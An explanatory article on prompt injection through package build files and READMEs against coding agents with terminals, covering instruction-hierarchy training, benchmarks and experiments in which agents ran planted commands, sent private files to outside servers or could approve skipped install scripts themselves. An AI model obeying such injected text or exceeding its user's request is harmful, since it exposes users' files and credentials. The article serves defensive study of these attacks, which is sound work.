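# Prompt injection through package build files in coding agents that run a terminal

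## How a coding agent meets package build files

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, including a terminal, in a loop. When a user asks the agent to install or repair a package, it reads files that strangers wrote. Many of those files exist to give instructions about which libraries to fetch and which commands to run, and in what order. An attacker can add instructions meant to make the model act against its user's wishes, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Build files also contain programs that run during installation. These programs could harm a machine long before language models existed, and reports often don't distinguish this danger from prompt injection.

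### The loop, the context window and the terminal

The model in a coding agent produces only text, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the actions that some of that text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as print a file. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output (the tool result) to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no further tool call. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

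The prompt is the only information the model has about its task. Its maximum size is the context window, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists the window's contents as the conversation so far, file contents, command output, system instructions, and CLAUDE.md, a file in which a project's owners keep standing instructions for the agent. A user's one-line request may therefore share the window with a thousand lines of a build script that someone else wrote. When the window fills, Claude Code compresses the conversation into a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early on. These could include a user's warning to be careful.

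In Codex, every item in the initial prompt is labeled with a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user, and assistant. Companies train their models to apply this kind of ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, when instructions conflict. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark.

A misreading can cause damage because the agent has a terminal. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command its user could run, including package managers and system utilities. Unless something else restricts it, a command from the agent can therefore read the user's private files and login keys and send them over the network. Products differ in how much they allow. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before each shell command, while its auto mode, now the usual starting mode, has a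 classifier review most actions and block risky ones. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. A successful injection into a chatbot produces harmful text that the user can still read and reject, whereas an agent may have run the command before anyone reads anything.

### Which build files run, and when

A build file specifies how to fetch, compile, configure or install a package. Build files can be plain documentation or programs. The same request to install a Python package may or may not run a stranger's code, depending on what the publisher uploaded.

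A README is documentation, so its setup steps do nothing until a person or an agent carries them out. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, trace what follows when an agent does. The developer delegates setup to the agent, which reads the project's files and extracts an install command. The package manager looks up the named package in an index of available packages and installs code that then runs on the developer's machine. Nobody in this chain compares the package's name, source or version with what the developer intended.

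A PKGBUILD, the build recipe on Arch Linux, is a shell script. The build tool makepkg executes the whole file, including the fields for the package's name, version and dependencies. The recipe can use anything available to the shell, as Arch Linux's manual page *PKGBUILD* notes. It also defines functions that makepkg calls during the build. An optional function verifies the downloaded sources before makepkg unpacks them. The functions that follow prepare the sources, update the version number, compile, test and package, in the order given in ArchWiki's *Creating packages*. They all run with the privileges of whoever started makepkg. A recipe can also include an install script, which the package manager, pacman, executes when it installs, upgrades or removes the finished package. Because pacman needs administrator rights to install software, that script has full access to the system.

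Users submit such recipes to the Arch User Repository (AUR), which is separate from Arch's official packages. ArchWiki's *Arch User Repository* warns that nobody has thoroughly vetted these recipes and that some have contained malicious code.

Python packages come in two formats. A wheel contains the finished files, which pip, the standard installer, copies into place. A source distribution contains source code that pip must first build by running a program the package specifies. In older projects, that program is setup.py. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, pip uses the source distribution when it cannot find a suitable wheel. The person typing the install command may not know which format they will get.

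Pip builds packages in what it calls an isolated environment, but this only keeps the build's dependencies separate from the user's. The build program can still read the user's files, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. The handbook cites a count in which 454 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages still shipped a setup.py in 2026. The file probably runs less often than that figure suggests, because a package can ship a wheel alongside it. Wheels only delay the danger, because their code runs when a program imports the package. A wheel can also install a startup file that current versions of Python run every time Python starts, even if no program imports the package.

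Installing a package with npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, used to run any preinstall, install and postinstall scripts that its dependencies contained. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm skips these scripts unless the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The new default also blocks the automatic compilation of native code, which GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes as an implicit install script. After an install, npm lists what it skipped for review and approval. This is an improvement, but it leaves two gaps that matter for agents. It doesn't block code that runs later, when the program loads the package. An agent trying to fix a broken install could also approve the skipped scripts itself, because approval is a terminal command.

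### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user on Arch Linux asks a coding agent to install a package that is only in the AUR. ArchWiki divides the work into acquiring the build files, verifying them, building the package and installing it. An agent that follows this procedure goes through roughly these stages, even when no one involved is malicious.

1. The user types the request, and the harness adds its standing instructions. If the agent is running inside a project that the user downloaded, an agent instruction file in that project may bring in a stranger's text before any work has begun.
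2. The agent looks the package up. The AUR page contains a description by the submitter and comments from other users, and both enter the context window as text.
3. The agent downloads the build files and opens them to check them. The whole PKGBUILD arrives as a tool result, remarks and all. No code from the package has run yet.
4. The agent starts makepkg. The PKGBUILD now runs as code with the user's privileges. It also fetches the original software, usually the work of someone other than the recipe's author, and the build and test scripts inside that software run as well.
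5. Whatever the build prints comes back as a tool result, so a stranger's program is now producing text for the model to read. If the build fails, the agent may open the software's README, search the web for the error or install a missing library, and each of these brings in more text. One of Bagmar and Saraf's test scenarios consists of an error message that suggests installing a package the attacker controls.
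6. Pacman installs the result, and the install script, if there is one, runs with administrator rights.
7. The agent may start the new program to see whether it works, which runs the stranger's code again. Then it reports to the user.

ArchWiki calls verification the most important step. A person can read a PKGBUILD with almost no risk, but an agent that reads one to check for malicious commands also exposes its model to any prompt injection in the file.

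### Two routes to harm

Things can go wrong in two separate ways during those stages. In the code route, the build file's code runs and does the damage. This can happen without the model being influenced by the file or even reading it, and a person who ran the same install command would suffer the same harm. In the text route, words in a file lead the model to take actions the user didn't ask for, such as running a command, editing a file or sending data somewhere. The file containing those words may never execute.

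The distinction between text the model reads and code the install runs determines which evidence is relevant. Training a model to disregard instructions in tool results does not stop a malicious install script that the model never opened. A scanner that looks for malicious code may miss malicious instructions written in English. A headline that an AI agent installed malware does not establish whether something deceived the model or the model simply ran a routine install of a poisoned package, as thousands of people may have done the same day.

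Agents do change the code route in one respect. Bagmar and Saraf argue that they remove the pause before a developer presses enter, when the developer might notice an odd web address or a misspelled name, and that this pause had kept careless installation survivable. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also cite research finding that developers judge packages by reputation and seldom review the code, so the pause may have offered less protection than their argument suggests.

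One incident can use both routes. In Bagmar and Saraf's threat model, the attacker edits a project's documentation so that the agent installs a package from the wrong source or under the wrong name, and the package's code then does the harm. The order could also be reversed, with install-time code writing an agent instruction file that the model loads in a later session. Whether the documentation case counts as prompt injection is partly a matter of definition. Bagmar and Saraf distinguish it from attacks on the model's reasoning because the planted line looks like any other setup step and the agent is doing the job its user gave it. But the file's text still causes an action the user would have refused, which is the essential feature of prompt injection.

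### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022. In its direct form, the attacker is the person typing, for instance a user who tries to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions or ignore its rules. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker leaves instructions in web pages, emails or documents that an application is likely to fetch for a model to process. The attacker does not need access to the conversation, and the victim is an innocent user. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and they named imported code from public repositories as one place where instructions could hide. They compared processing retrieved text to running untrusted software, because the model in effect executes the text. That was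 partly an analogy in 2023, but it is nearly literal for an agent with a terminal.

Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers prevent it by fixing the structure of the database query before inserting the user's text, so that the database cannot parse the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy does not work for prompt injection because ordinary language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that a parser can use to tell commands from data. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

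The role labels ought to fill the gap, but writing style can outweigh them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. Then they gave models text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In one model, the classifier rated the text about 88% user and 9% tool. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

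An agent installing packages can't ignore every instruction in a tool result, because someone who asks it to set up a project usually wants it to follow the README. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that a more selective system would have to identify new instructions inside the data and then decide whether to follow them. The paper treats this as an open research problem and leaves open whether it can be solved ("if attainable").

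### Attack success rates, and why behaviour varies

A model with no built-in boundary still does not obey everything it reads. The usual measure of how often it does is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues asked agents with a terminal to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. An attempt succeeded if the agent uploaded the file. Over 100 attempts, ordinary injected commands succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against most of the models and 26% of the time against the weakest. A different style of injected text succeeded 56 to 70% of the time across all the models.

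An attack success rate therefore describes a combination of model, harness, task and attack, and it is unsafe to quote it as a property of the model alone. Liu and colleagues report rates from 41% to 84% for 314 attacks planted in coding rule files, measured by the commands the agents executed. They tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two widely used coding tools, so the figures show what could happen with those versions but are weak evidence about current ones.

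A rate between 0 and 100% can arise because some attacks work and others do not, or because the same attack works on one run and fails on the next. Results can vary between runs because a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose that after reading a suspicious line, a model has a 95% chance of starting a sentence that questions it and a 5% chance of starting one that goes along with it. Most runs will then look safe. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a run that starts by going along with the line tends to keep doing so.

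The loop magnifies such differences. If one run opens the README first and another opens the PKGBUILD, they get different tool results, and the model works from different prompts from then on. Package indexes and web pages also change between runs.

Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of model and harness on eight of their attack scenarios, running each combination ten times per scenario with the same prompt. In 56 of the 72 pairings of agent and scenario, the agent either caught the attack in all ten runs or missed it in all ten. In the other 16, it caught the attack in some runs and missed it in others, even though the files and the request were the same. Someone who tested one of those 16 only once could have concluded either that the agent was safe or that it was not.

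## What instruction-hierarchy training does, and what its own tests show

Developers try to make prompt injection succeed less often by training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI has described its version of this training in detail since 2024. In OpenAI's tests, trained models were much better at resisting injected instructions that contradicted higher-ranked ones. These tests are less informative about build files, where a malicious step may not contradict anything the user said.

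### The ranking

OpenAI ranks system messages, which contain the company's own rules, above developer messages, which come from the maker of an application. User messages rank third, and tool results rank lowest. OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that an instruction with higher authority overrides one with lower authority.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a procedure. The procedure starts with every response the model could give and goes through the sources of instructions from highest-ranked to lowest. At each source, it keeps only the remaining responses that the source's instructions permit. If that would leave no responses, the model disregards that source's instructions.

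Suppose a system message requires answers in JSON and the user asks for a list of a project's dependencies. The two are compatible, so the model should give the list in JSON. If a file the model reads along the way contains an instruction to answer in plain text, that instruction conflicts with the system message, and the model should ignore it. If the same file also contains an instruction to sort the list alphabetically, the model should follow it under the rule as written, because it conflicts with nothing.

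### The 2024 proposal and its critics

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed instruction-hierarchy training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They traced prompt injection and several other attacks to one weakness in models, which often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the application developer's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. Their ranking of instruction sources had no separate developer level, but OpenAI added one later.

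Wallace and colleagues divide lower-ranked instructions into aligned ones, which share the goals of the higher-ranked instructions, and misaligned ones, which oppose those goals or have nothing to do with them. The model should follow aligned instructions. It should ignore misaligned ones if it can carry on without them, and refuse if it can't. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request for answers in Spanish is aligned, but an order to become a gardening assistant or a request to explain a physics equation is misaligned.

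Aligned and misaligned instructions needed different training examples. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. They then trained the model to respond as it would have to the complete request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to respond as though it had never seen them. For web browsing, they created examples of misaligned instructions by training a second model to write instructions that misled the first, and inserted these into search results.

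Wallace and colleagues simplified the case of tool results by assuming that every instruction in them was misaligned. That assumption works when a user wants last night's basketball score, but it would be wrong when a user wants an agent to follow a README. They knew that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but become much worse at following instructions in general. They left a finer rule for tool results to future work.

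The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing the trained model with a copy fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63%. The only tool injections in the training data came from the web browser, but resistance to injections from other tools also improved. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the copy did, except on two sets of innocent requests written to look like attacks. They also tried describing the hierarchy in the system message instead, which helped far less than training.

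The first criticism came within days, when Willison objected in a blog post also titled *The Instruction Hierarchy* that "improved" is not good enough against an attacker who will keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues had conceded that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried common injection techniques on GPT-4o mini, a model with this protection, and found that the protection made little difference. He concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" (reported in Willison, 2024, *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*). Rehberger's result is now out of date because later models resist far more attacks, but Willison's objection still applies to any model that fails some of the time.

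### IH-Challenge

Reinforcement learning is an obvious way to try to teach a model which instructions take priority. The model answers a prompt containing conflicting instructions, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Guo and colleagues name three difficulties with applying this method naively.

- A model may fail a test because the instructions are too complicated for it, even if it ranks them correctly. Training on such failures teaches the wrong lesson.
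- Conflicts can be subtle, and a language model acting as judge makes mistakes. In one example, a system message asked for a lower-case label and an attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly gave the lower-case label, and the judge declared the attacker the winner.
- Models find shortcuts. A model that refuses every request mentioning a password never leaks one, but it is not much use.

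The IH-Challenge dataset addresses the first two difficulties with very simple tasks that a short Python script can grade. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as an order never to reveal a PIN or to answer only in valid JSON, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. The script checks the answer only against the high-ranked instruction, so it works whatever the attacker puts in the slot. Some tasks combine two to six such rules, and others ask the model to extract something from a message and print it in a strict format. To discourage shortcuts, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them.

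During training, a separate attacker model without safety training writes the message that fills the slot. It drafts a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the script passed the answer, and revises. When it stops or runs out of attempts, its last message goes into the slot. The model in training then answers several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that passed. The attacker is not trained, but its attacks get harder because the model it tests them on keeps improving. The researchers also mixed in ordinary tasks such as writing and tool use to protect the model's other abilities.

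They applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 instruction-hierarchy benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Robustness on an internal static test of agentic injection | 44% | 100% |
| Robustness on CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
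| Tasks on which human attackers eventually succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Science questions answered correctly (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Learning to guard PINs also made the model better at applying a safety policy to difficult conversations, which were not among the training tasks and which no script could have graded. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about how instructions rank.

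There is less evidence on tool results. Guo and colleagues' policy ranks tool results lowest, but neither the training examples they print nor their examples of judging errors show an attack in a tool result. The attacks are in user messages in the first set and developer messages in the second. The benchmark conflicts they label by role are also between system, developer and user messages. The improvement on tool results therefore seems to depend largely on the model applying what it learned from other conflicts, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2024.

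The training carried over completely to the internal test, where the model got a perfect score. That test uses a fixed set of attacks, some of which try to make an agent send malicious emails, so it doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. On CyberSecEval 2, the training improved the score by only three points. The untrained model had less room to improve there, but the trained model still failed 9% of the time.

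Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks. The attackers revised their attempts as they went, and the bounty for each combination of task type and system was usually $510. The 11.7% in the table is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt worked. Of all attempts, 0.4% worked. Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer reduced the share of tasks with a successful attempt to 7.1%. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, and the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

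The last two rows show that the model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, while its scores on science and mathematics questions held steady. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary for general readers, prints these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", which is too generous. There is a tradeoff between robustness and usefulness. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, while the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. None of the capability tests measured whether the model still carries out legitimate steps in a README.

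### Training and tests since then

Guo and colleagues always held either the attacker or the defender fixed, and wondered what would happen if both trained at once. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system that trains both. GPT-Red, the attacker, is rewarded for making a defender model fail, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Depending on the scenario, GPT-Red controls part of a local file, an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. These scenarios are much closer to a coding agent's situation than a dispute over a PIN is. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

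The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection through developer tools and web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often than direct ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

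Some older tests no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's safety report, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score on a test of prompt injections through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%, and by September OpenAI had retired the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that month, reports scores of 99.99% against direct attacks that try to override system or developer instructions and 99.79% against indirect injection, up from 96.23%. Both scores come from OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, and OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks produced with the same approach. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with a separate set of 1,810 attacks on agents doing coding and other computer work. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would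 succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's and Gray Swan's results are closer than they look, because OpenAI's percentages are averages over single queries, while Gray Swan's 8.5% covers 15 tries by the attacker. If the tries are independent, this corresponds to an average success rate of at least 0.6% per try, which is still roughly three times the failure rate in OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection. Neither result isolates the effect of hierarchy training, because Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

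The broadest outside comparison is *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) from the security firm HiddenLayer. They ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. On average, the models obeyed the higher-ranked source in 84.6% of conflicts between system and user, and in 69.6% of conflicts between the user and a tool result. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other, with some large exceptions. Grok 4.20, run with reasoning, scored 92.7% on system-user conflicts but 61.2% on user-tool conflicts. So a model can learn to rank the system above the user without learning to resist instructions in files.

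The best models did much better than the average. GPT 5.4 scored 97.2% on tool results, up from 89.3% for GPT 5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in all five runs. On average, the models resisted unauthorised tool actions 77.7% of the time, but changes to the format or language of their answers only 49.8% of the time. This pattern is better for a coding agent than the reverse, because an answer in the wrong language does less harm than an unwanted command.

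McCauley and colleagues' benchmark includes a simulated coding agent that finds a conflicting instruction in a project's README. The user's task requires the agent to read the file, but the benchmark treats tool results as information that has no authority to give new instructions. It therefore tests whether a model ignores unauthorized instructions in a README, but not how the model behaves when the user has asked it to do what the README says. Because the benchmark compares finished models rather than the same model before and after hierarchy training, it can't show how much that training contributed to a good score.

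### Why build files are a hard case

A user might tell a coding agent to set up a project by following its README, which contains nine necessary commands and a malicious one. That request gives the file some authority, so the agent has to judge each command separately. The instruction hierarchy helps only if the malicious command conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

Whether there is a conflict depends on what the text does and which version of the rule the model applies. Under a third rule, a default in OpenAI's first Model Spec, instructions in tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). The table applies each rule as written to three kinds of text.

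| Text in the build file | Follow if compatible (Guo and colleagues) | Follow if aligned (Wallace and colleagues) | Treat as information by default (first Model Spec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to drop the user's task | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Adds an unrelated task, such as sending a private file elsewhere | No conflict unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it | Reject | Reject |
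| Gives a harmful step that looks like ordinary setup | No visible conflict | Appears aligned | The user's request appears to lift the default |

Text that contradicts the user's instructions is the easiest to handle. The agent can't both install the package and abandon the installation, so every version of the rule leads to the same action. Most IH-Challenge tasks train models on a similar conflict, since the attacker wins only by making the model break an explicit instruction.

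An instruction to do an unrelated task is harder to recognise as an attack, because the agent could follow it and still finish the installation. The agent has to notice that sending a private file to a stranger has nothing to do with installing software. Wallace and colleagues' definition counts such unrelated instructions as misaligned. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, a model can fail by obeying an unauthorised instruction even when it could still complete the user's task.

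A harmful step that looks like ordinary setup, as in Bagmar and Saraf's documentation attacks, contains no such clue, because installing a dependency is part of what the user asked for. The step is malicious because of who controls the package, and the context window may not include that information, so a model could apply the ranking perfectly and still run the command.

A README step that installs malware conflicts with the user's unstated wish to avoid malware, and that wish outranks anything in a README. OpenAI's rules also allow for unstated wishes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in the details itself while keeping careful control of real-world side effects. But the agent has to recognise the step as harmful before it can see the conflict, and recognising the harm is the difficult part. Once a model recognises that a command installs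 malware, it already has reason enough not to run it, so ranking the instructions adds little.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. For a filter that inspects text before it reaches an agent, it compares spotting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. An agent is better placed than a filter because it has the user's request and can look up who publishes a package or compare a web address with the one on the project's official site. Training could make a model more inclined to check, but that would be training in verification, and a model could learn which instructions take priority without ever verifying anything.

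IH-Challenge can't provide that training in its present form. Its scripts grade each answer against an explicit higher-ranked instruction, so the dataset can't include a harmful step that violates no such instruction. GPT-Red's training is more promising, because each scenario defines success by what the attacker achieves. A defender that leaked data by following a disguised setup step would lose its reward even if the step contradicted no instruction. Defenders must also finish the original task, so they can't win by refusing to read the file. OpenAI does not report separate results for attacks disguised as setup steps, so how much the training helps against them is unknown.

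Agent instruction files weaken the ranking further. The model may receive such a file as guidance for the whole session, which would give a stranger's text more authority than an ordinary tool result has.

Users and developers can create the missing conflict by giving more explicit instructions. If one of them says that packages may come only from a named index, a README step that fetches a package from somewhere else contradicts a higher-ranked instruction, and hierarchy training applies. McCauley and colleagues' results give some support to being explicit. Adding a detailed warning about injected instructions to the system message raised average resistance to injections in tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. The gains ranged from 58 points for Grok 4.20 to almost nothing for Qwen 3 235B-A22B, which stayed near 5%. A rule about sources would also block some honest projects that need software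 from elsewhere, and it would not stop an attacker who uploads a malicious package to the permitted index under a plausible name.

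## Controlled experiments with malicious project files

The instruction hierarchy offers little help when a harmful setup step looks normal, so researchers have to measure how agents respond to such steps. In a controlled experiment, they plant malicious text or code in a project, give an agent an ordinary task and record what happens. Across six such experiments from 2025 and 2026, attack success rates ranged from a few percent to more than 80% of runs. Most of this evidence concerns text in documentation and agent instruction files. Only one experiment made much use of real build files, in one of its four tasks. It planted code in those files and did not try to persuade the model.

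*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) focused on instructions planted in agent instruction files, and *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on READMEs. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of file, as well as source code, and recorded separately whether the agent read an instruction and whether it obeyed. *CodeIPI* is a small benchmark in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of model tests. It places instructions in bug reports, code comments, READMEs and configuration files.

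The other two studies tested malicious code. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put it in build files and test files. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested text in messages, documents and web pages, as well as a package containing malicious code.

| Experiment | Agent and model | Where the attack was | Runs | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Cursor's automatic choice | Text in agent instruction files | 2,826 | The agent ran a command matching the planted instruction |
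| Kao and colleagues | Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Text in READMEs | Three samples of 200 READMEs per main test | Private data reached an outside server |
| Day and colleagues | opencode with gpt-oss-120b | Text in READMEs, source code and agent instruction files | 1,261 in the main README test | The agent ran a planted, harmless script |
| Inspect Evals | A simple agent with a terminal, five models | Text in bug reports, comments, READMEs and configuration files | 45 tasks per model, 10 of them clean | The agent exposed a planted secret, ran a marked command or altered certain files |
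| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4, plus smaller comparisons | Code in build files and test files | 1,920 in the main test | A test server received a file from the agent's machine |
| Zhao and colleagues | OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with five models | Text in chats, emails, documents and web pages, and code in a package | 169 per model | The attack influenced the run and achieved its goal |

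### Malicious text in documentation and agent instruction files

The 41% to 84% range given earlier for attacks on Cursor and Copilot comes from the experiment by Liu and colleagues. They started from a public library of tests that security teams use to check their monitoring. The tests covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They removed obviously hostile words from the test descriptions and inserted each of the 314 resulting instructions into a rule file, a type of agent instruction file. They then asked the agent to refactor a project according to those rules. No command needed approval, and each test ran once, for at most three minutes.

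With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one of the projects, the researchers also ran two models in both Cursor and Copilot. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out either 73.9% or 76.8% in Cursor (the paper gives both figures) and 41.1% in Copilot. Changing the harness therefore changed the success rate by about 17 percentage points for Claude and more than 30 for Gemini.

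The headline figure combines mild and serious attacks. Instructions to gather information about the system succeeded 91.1% of the time, but some only listed settings that an agent might look up for innocent reasons. Instructions to send data out of the machine succeeded 55.6% of the time (25 of 45 tests). The scoring program also counted partial matches between the expected and executed commands, but a manual check of 339 cases suggests this had a limited effect. The check agreed with the program 99.1% of the time and found that 89.6% of successful attacks had run in full.

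For 20 of the attacks, the researchers changed the text around the instruction without changing its goal, and the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19 depending on the wording. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but this effect of wording is likely to last. A low success rate against one fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. The researchers also tested whether removing the agent's direct access to the terminal would help. In 277 of 314 tests, the agent wrote malicious code into the project's source files, where it could run the next time the developer started the program.

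Kao and colleagues tested a scenario closer to package installation. They collected 500 READMEs from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each. The agent was asked to install the software, while the attacker tried to obtain a private file. An attempt counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, which is a stricter test than whether the agent ran a matching command. In the conditions most favourable to the attacker, up to 85% of attempts succeeded, with similar results across programming languages.

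This 85% is a maximum for a single agent running a model from early 2025. Some of the results that divide attacks by goal come from only seven trials per condition, so a single run changes the rate by 14 points. The researchers also tested four other models in a simulation, where an attack counted as successful if the model called a function that would have leaked data. The models did so in 46% to 79% of cases. Because no data was actually leaked, Kao and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the main results.

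In another of their tests, OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the private file and issued a correct command to send it out, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers call this a capability gap rather than a security gap because the model had obeyed the attacker. That description is right about the model but understates the role of the sandbox, which kept the data on the machine.

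### Reading an instruction and carrying it out

An attack that relies on text can fail because the agent never opens the file or because it opens the file and does not obey. Day and colleagues measured these separately. They define reachability as the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file, and compliance as the share of those sessions in which it then carries out the instruction. The attack success rate is the product of the two:

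attack success rate = reachability × compliance

Researchers asked an agent to explain what each of 100 open-source projects did and how it was organised. The request didn't require running anything, but an instruction in the README told the agent to run a script that printed two markers. The agent ran the script in roughly a third of 1,261 sessions.

The researchers grouped projects by modularity, meaning how far their code divides into separate, interacting parts. A language model scored each project from 1 to 10.

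| Modularity score | Opened the README | Obeyed after opening it | Obeyed, as a share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

In all three groups the agent nearly always opened the README, so most of the variation came from what it did next. The pattern differed for source files, which the agent sometimes did not open. An end-to-end rate of 10% could come from an agent that rarely reads malicious text but often obeys it, or from one that reads it constantly and usually resists. The first agent would become much more vulnerable if its next task required reading more files.

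Defenders can't easily keep injected text from reaching an agent that installs packages, because the agent needs to read the README and the harness loads agent instruction files automatically. They can do more to limit what the agent does after reading the text, for example by requiring approval before a command runs.

Day and colleagues recommend modular code as a defence, but their evidence doesn't establish that it works. They compared different projects, which also varied in language and purpose, and did not reorganise any project to see whether the rate fell. The advice would also be of little use to someone installing a stranger's package, since the stranger decides how to organise the code.

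A more direct test of a defence used ten of the projects, with 1,000 sessions per condition. Adding an agent instruction file that prohibited running scripts found in the project reduced the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. In 17% of sessions, the model cited the policy before declining. The researchers describe the instruction file as a soft layer of protection, which an attacker could get around by rewriting the text.

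The prohibition did not interfere with the user's task in this experiment because the user only wanted an explanation. It would seriously hinder someone installing software, since a PKGBUILD is itself a script found in a project. A narrower rule might be practical, but the experiment did not test one.

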